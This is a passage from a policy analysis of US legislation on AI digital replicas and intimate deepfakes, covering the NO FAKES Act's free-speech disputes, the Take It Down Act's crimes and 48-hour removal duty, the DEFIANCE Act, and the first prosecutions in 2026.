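The main addition in 2026 was the counter-notice, a formal way for users to contest a removal. Earlier versions had none, which open-internet groups had criticized, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The sponsors also exempted nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions, adjusted the rules for music streaming services, and raised the minimum penalty for a false notice from $5,000 to $25,000.

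In June 2026 the committee added protection for people who publish a replica that resembles someone by pure coincidence. The protection applies only if the person resembled is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. The committee also stopped counting characters that players customize in video games as user uploads.

### Who supported it

SAG-AFTRA, the main US actors' union, and the record industry have supported the proposal since the 2023 draft. The Motion Picture Association and OpenAI endorsed the 2024 bill. In April 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar's office listed YouTube as an endorser of the new version. TikTok was not on that list but endorsed the 2026 bill.

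IBM has backed every version, from the 2023 draft to the 2026 bill. Mike Harney, IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, said in May 2026 that the bill "safeguards individuals from unauthorized AI replication of their images, voices, or likenesses".

Many of these supporters would gain something specific. Record labels could sue on behalf of singers under exclusive contract. SAG-AFTRA could negotiate its own terms for replicas. AI companies would get protection for general-purpose tools, and platforms would get a safe harbor. These benefits probably help explain how the sponsors assembled such an unusual coalition, though they do not mean the supporters were insincere about the harm.

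Spotify praised the improvements in the 2026 bill but told Senator Marsha Blackburn's office that there was "still work to do".

### The free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has been one of the bill's most persistent critics. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argued on the group's behalf that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The free-speech group FIRE and NetChoice, a technology industry association, also oppose the bill.

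In Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Amy Bos of NetChoice complained of a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much lawful material. Supporters answer that the bill punishes false notices and exempts legitimate speech. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which favors stronger intellectual property rights, said the fear of over-censorship was speculation that overlooks harm already happening to creators and others. It made this argument in *Fact Check* (2026), a reply to the Electronic Frontier Foundation about the 2025 bill.

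Bos has the better argument on incentives. A platform that leaves up a disputed post risks $25,000 and the plaintiff's legal fees, while the bill has no penalty for removing a lawful post. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believed that a post was not a digital replica. But that limit does not cover a platform that knew a post was a replica and reasonably believed it was satire, and mistakes seem most likely in those cases.

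The penalty for false notices would deter some abuse, since a complainant who does not consider in good faith whether an exception applies would owe at least $25,000. But the same penalty would apply to counter-notices. A person who posted one parody would risk $5,000 if a court found it unlawful, and at least $25,000 if the court also found that they had filed a counter-notice without considering the exceptions in good faith.

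Bos also called the counter-notice system "unworkable", which may be too strong, since a professional filmmaker could find a notary without much trouble. But a teenager or an anonymous critic might well give up, especially as the platform would pass their name and address to the complainant. Even without a counter-notice, a complainant could ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the user. The clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order, even if no judge had ruled that the post was unlawful.

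### Would satire be safe?

The bill exempts replicas used in genuine news, documentaries and biographical works. A documentary or biographical work loses the exemption if it gives the false impression that the person took part. The bill also exempts "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", if the use is consistent with the public interest. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

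Cruz worried that the bill might still restrict satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI images and videos that President Trump often shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Onion's written jokes are safe because the bill covers only sounds and images. Whether Trump's posts counted as satire would depend on their content. An obviously absurd video of an opponent probably would, but a realistic fake confession with no evident joke might not.

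Cruz's most useful example is a set of 2026 videos that show Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, as the Batman villain the Joker. If Bass's face is realistic and recognizable, the videos contain digital replicas, and the people who posted them presumably knew that she had not agreed, so they would need an exception. They would very likely have one, because few viewers would think the mayor had really become the Joker, and mocking a politician is a standard form of political criticism. A court would still have to interpret "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", which the bill does not define.

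The larger danger is delay. Suppose Bass sent a notice two weeks before an election and the platform removed a video. Even if the video's creator found a notary the same day, the platform could not restore it before election day without giving up its safe harbor. If Bass sued, the video would have to stay down longer. The creator could win and still have to pay their own lawyers, unless the court found that Bass had sued in bad faith.

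Labelling a video as AI-generated would not be a defense. This makes sense for a fake song, since a label does not give the singer back control of their voice, but less so for political speech, where the main harm is deception and a clear label can prevent it. The sponsors could reduce the risk to satire by requiring platforms to restore posts after a valid counter-notice and by protecting platforms that reasonably believe an exception applies.

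### The effect on state law

The bill would only partly fix the unevenness of state laws that IBM complained about. It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, but not claims under state law as it existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore remain in force, but the bill would largely override a similar law that another state passed in 2026.

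States could also keep or pass laws specifically on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, so the election deepfake laws that many states have adopted would not be affected.

Bos objected that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised", and NetChoice is right on this point. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office had promised "a workable national standard" in 2025. The bill would give people in every state a minimum level of protection, but national companies would still have to follow the older state laws.

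### From committee approval to Cruz's objections

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office called the approval unanimous, as did Manfredi (2026) in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*. But Senators Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, all Republicans, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Padilla said that the bill had improved substantially but that its duties for music streaming services, video game developers, user-content platforms of all sizes and others still needed attention.

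Blackburn was meanwhile trying to put the bill into a larger package. A spokesperson told Roll Call that Blackburn was leading negotiations with the White House on legislation that would preempt some state AI laws and include NO FAKES, age verification requirements and the Kids Online Safety Act.

This gave NO FAKES another possible route through Congress, but tied it to the much more divisive question of whether to block state AI laws. Republicans had already failed in 2025 to agree on a five-year block. According to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the new package had no realistic path through the Senate.

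Cruz later described this advice in an interview, saying that the bill needed 60 votes and that he did not know of a single Democrat who supported it. PolitiQuote's *I don't see a path that [No Fakes] actually gets to pass* labels the remark as being about NO FAKES, but that is almost certainly a mistake. Cruz must have meant the package, because Coons, the lead sponsor of NO FAKES, is a Democrat, and so were seven of its 15 cosponsors in June.

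On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES on its own by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, citing free speech, but offered to keep working with Blackburn on the text. Coons called NO FAKES "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", pointing to its hearings, committee work and bipartisan support. Cruz blocked a second request on 17 November.

The bill may have the votes to pass despite Cruz's objections. Senate leaders could schedule an ordinary vote, but that would use scarce floor time. The House would also have to pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027.

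If the bill lapses, the next attempt will need some new leaders. Klobuchar is leaving to become governor of Minnesota, and Tillis did not seek re-election. Blackburn's term runs until January 2031, but she has been running for governor of Tennessee and would have to leave the Senate to take that office.

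## Liability for intimate deepfakes

IBM's third request is the only one Congress has turned into law, though not through the bill IBM backed. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't let victims sue. IBM's preferred bill, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, would let them, but it has never left committee.

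Montgomery and New argued that "revenge porn" was an old problem that deepfakes were making worse. The abuse mainly targeted women, had already reached minors, and could lead to extortion. They therefore wanted both criminal and civil liability for distributing such material or threatening to do so.

### The bill IBM endorsed

The current text, the US House of Representatives' *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (2025), covers realistic images and videos digitally created or altered to show an identifiable person nude or in sexual activity. It does not cover unaltered images, so posting a real photograph of a former partner would not violate it. Victims of that kind of posting could already sue under a 2022 federal law, but IBM had asked for criminal liability too, whether or not the images were made with AI.

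A victim could sue anyone who disclosed a fake while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the victim had not consented. The victim could recover the defendant's profits, punitive damages and legal fees, plus either actual damages or a fixed $150,000. The fixed sum would help victims who could not easily put a dollar value on their distress. A court could also order the defendant to stop showing the image, and let the victim sue under a pseudonym. Consent would count only if the victim had signed a plain-language agreement describing the image. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defense.

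The bill would also make it a crime to disclose a fake, or threaten to, with the intent to harass the victim or with reckless disregard for the harm it would cause. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, or 10 if the fake could reasonably be expected to facilitate violence or affect government proceedings, including the running of an election. The bill sets no higher penalty when the victim is a minor, although IBM had asked for one. Someone who was only threatened with disclosure could not sue.

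The criminal part is also loosely drafted. It defines consent but does not require prosecutors to prove that the victim had not given it. The bill's exception for matters of public concern applies only to lawsuits, so a journalist who published a fake to expose a smear campaign would have a defense if the person shown sued, but might not have one if prosecuted.

Representative Joe Morelle has introduced the bill in three successive Congresses. The version that IBM endorsed had 58 cosponsors, 54 of them Democrats, but ProPublica's *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* page records no action after its referral to the House Judiciary Committee in May 2023. A Senate version followed in 2024, and both lapsed in January 2025. Morelle and Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Its text is a 100% match with the 2023 version, according to wtfvote.us' *Preventing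 Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* page. It went back to the same committee and was still there in April 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* page. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The crime in the Take It Down Act

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the law that did pass, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It prohibits knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". To count as a forgery, an image must be "indistinguishable" from an authentic one to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. This test is stricter than the "realistic" standard in Morelle's bill, so a humiliating but visibly flawed fake might not qualify. A defendant might also argue that a prominent label made the fake distinguishable.

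If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern. For a forgery, they must also show that the victim did not consent to its publication. For a real image, they must instead show that the publisher knew or should have known that the victim expected privacy. If the victim is a minor, they must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually.

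| What IBM asked for | Morelle's bill | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| A crime of distributing AI-made images | Yes, up to 2 years, or 10 in some cases | Yes, up to 2 years |
| A crime of distributing real images | No | Yes, up to 2 years |
| A crime of threatening to distribute | Yes, for altered images | Yes, up to 18 months for fakes of adults |
| Harsher penalties when the victim is a minor | No | Yes, up to 3 years for publishing |
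| A right for victims to sue | Yes, for altered images | No |

The Take It Down Act therefore does more of what IBM asked for on criminal liability than IBM's preferred bill would have. The extra year in prison for images of minors may not seem "particularly severe", but the offense excludes child pornography, which other federal laws punish much more heavily.

The main gap is that victims have no right to sue. After a conviction, the court must order the offender to pay restitution, but a victim gets no restitution if prosecutors don't take the case. With a right to sue, the victim could act without prosecutors and would not have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. The victim would still have to find out who made or posted the fake, and that person might be unable to pay $150,000.

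*Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), an analysis from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), reports that more than 100 organizations endorsed the Take It Down Act but names only three as examples. Microsoft is one of them and IBM is not, so the analysis does not show whether IBM supported the act. IBM's 2024 endorsement of Morelle's bill does not show this either, because the two texts differ so much.

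### The 48-hour removal duty

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It does not apply to email or broadband providers. The person shown, or someone authorized to act for them, must send a signed request that gives the image's location and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

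The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. It can treat a failure to "reasonably comply" as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek civil penalties. The Act does not let victims sue a platform that ignores them. IBM's paper did not request any of this, but the duty is close to what Padilla called for in Seoul.

Free-speech advocates worry that people will misuse the removal system to censor lawful material. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that the removal duty potentially covers more content than the crime does. The Act's text supports that reading, since the duty has no exception for matters of public concern. Suppose someone falsely claims to be the person in an adult performer's lawful video. The platform has two days to investigate, and it risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves the video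 up. If it removes the video in good faith because the posting appears unlawful, the Act shields it from lawsuits even if the posting turns out to be lawful. Unlike NO FAKES, the Act gives the performer no formal way to contest the removal and sets no penalty for false requests.

The best defense of the takedown duty is that it covers only intimate images, so it puts far less political speech at stake than the other two bills. Delay is also unusually harmful to victims, because others can copy an image within hours. The FTC can act only over valid requests, and a platform that took care to check a doubtful request could argue that it had reasonably complied. These points justify a short deadline, but not the lack of safeguards. Congress could add a counter-notice and a penalty for false requests without giving platforms more time.

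### Enforcement in 2026

The criminal ban took effect as soon as Trump signed it, and the first person convicted under it, in April 2026, was James Strahler of Ohio. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims through calls, texts and web postings, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reported that he sent messages to at least six women.

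In September a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years. Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Since the Take It Down Act allows at most three years per offense, the other charges probably account for most of the sentence. But Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes, so the case still supports IBM's argument for a federal baseline.

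In May, prosecutors in New York charged two more men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. The US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that they posted thousands of images and videos of victims including celebrities, elected officials and acquaintances. The material drew millions of views, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026). These cases look more like direct tests of the new law because they center on publishing the fakes.

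Federal authorities also seized CFAKE.com, a website that published fake nudes of famous women. The US Department of Justice described the seizure as enforcement of the Act in *United States Seizes Domain Names*. In *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, Cole (2026) reported that Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, had seized sites with sexual images of 1,200 people.

The FTC has moved more cautiously against platforms and does not appear to have brought a case against one yet. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a dedicated complaints site.

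### The DEFIANCE Act and the right to sue

The DEFIANCE Act would create most of the civil liability IBM wanted. It would extend the 2022 right to sue over real intimate images to sexually explicit deepfakes. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared one without consent, requested and received one, or kept one intending to share it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Fixed damages would be $150,000, as in Morelle's bill, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have 10 years to sue after discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later.

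The bill goes further than Morelle's because it also covers people who make a deepfake but never publish it. That could help someone who has only been threatened, since a person who threatens to release a deepfake has often made it or is keeping it to share.

Some digital-rights advocates prefer this approach. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* campaign describes the bill as specific enough to protect online speech from censorship, and the Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed an earlier version for similar reasons. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected in 2024 that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The current bill would hold individuals liable, not the platforms where others share deepfakes, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*.

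The Senate passed the bill unanimously twice, in 2024 and on 13 January 2026. The second vote came amid an uproar over sexual AI images on Elon Musk's platform X, as Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported. The House had not voted on the bill by 2 December.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads the House bill with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. Four people working on it told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). The four were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so their account may be one-sided. But Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, called it a "very important piece of legislation" and did not object to its content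 or give a date for a vote. According to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026), Hilton, who says there are more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her online, returned to the Capitol to press for a vote on 17 November.

### Why Congress acted on this request

The Take It Down Act had broad support. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. NAAG notes that every state already had some protection against the sharing of intimate images. Goldman's blog, though hostile to the law, described the technology industry's support as "overwhelming". Melania Trump led the effort to pass the law, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026).

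Cruz took this role even though he opposed the election bill and has twice blocked NO FAKES. A likely reason, though this is an inference, is that objections to those bills centered on political speech and satire, and few senators would want to defend a fake nude on either ground.

The choice of committee may have mattered too. The Take It Down Act amended communications law and went through the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Morelle's bill and the House version of the DEFIANCE Act both went to the Judiciary Committee, and neither has come out of it. This is also an inference, and three bills are too few to prove it. But the Senate voted unanimously for the DEFIANCE Act twice, which suggests that the right to sue did not stall for lack of support.
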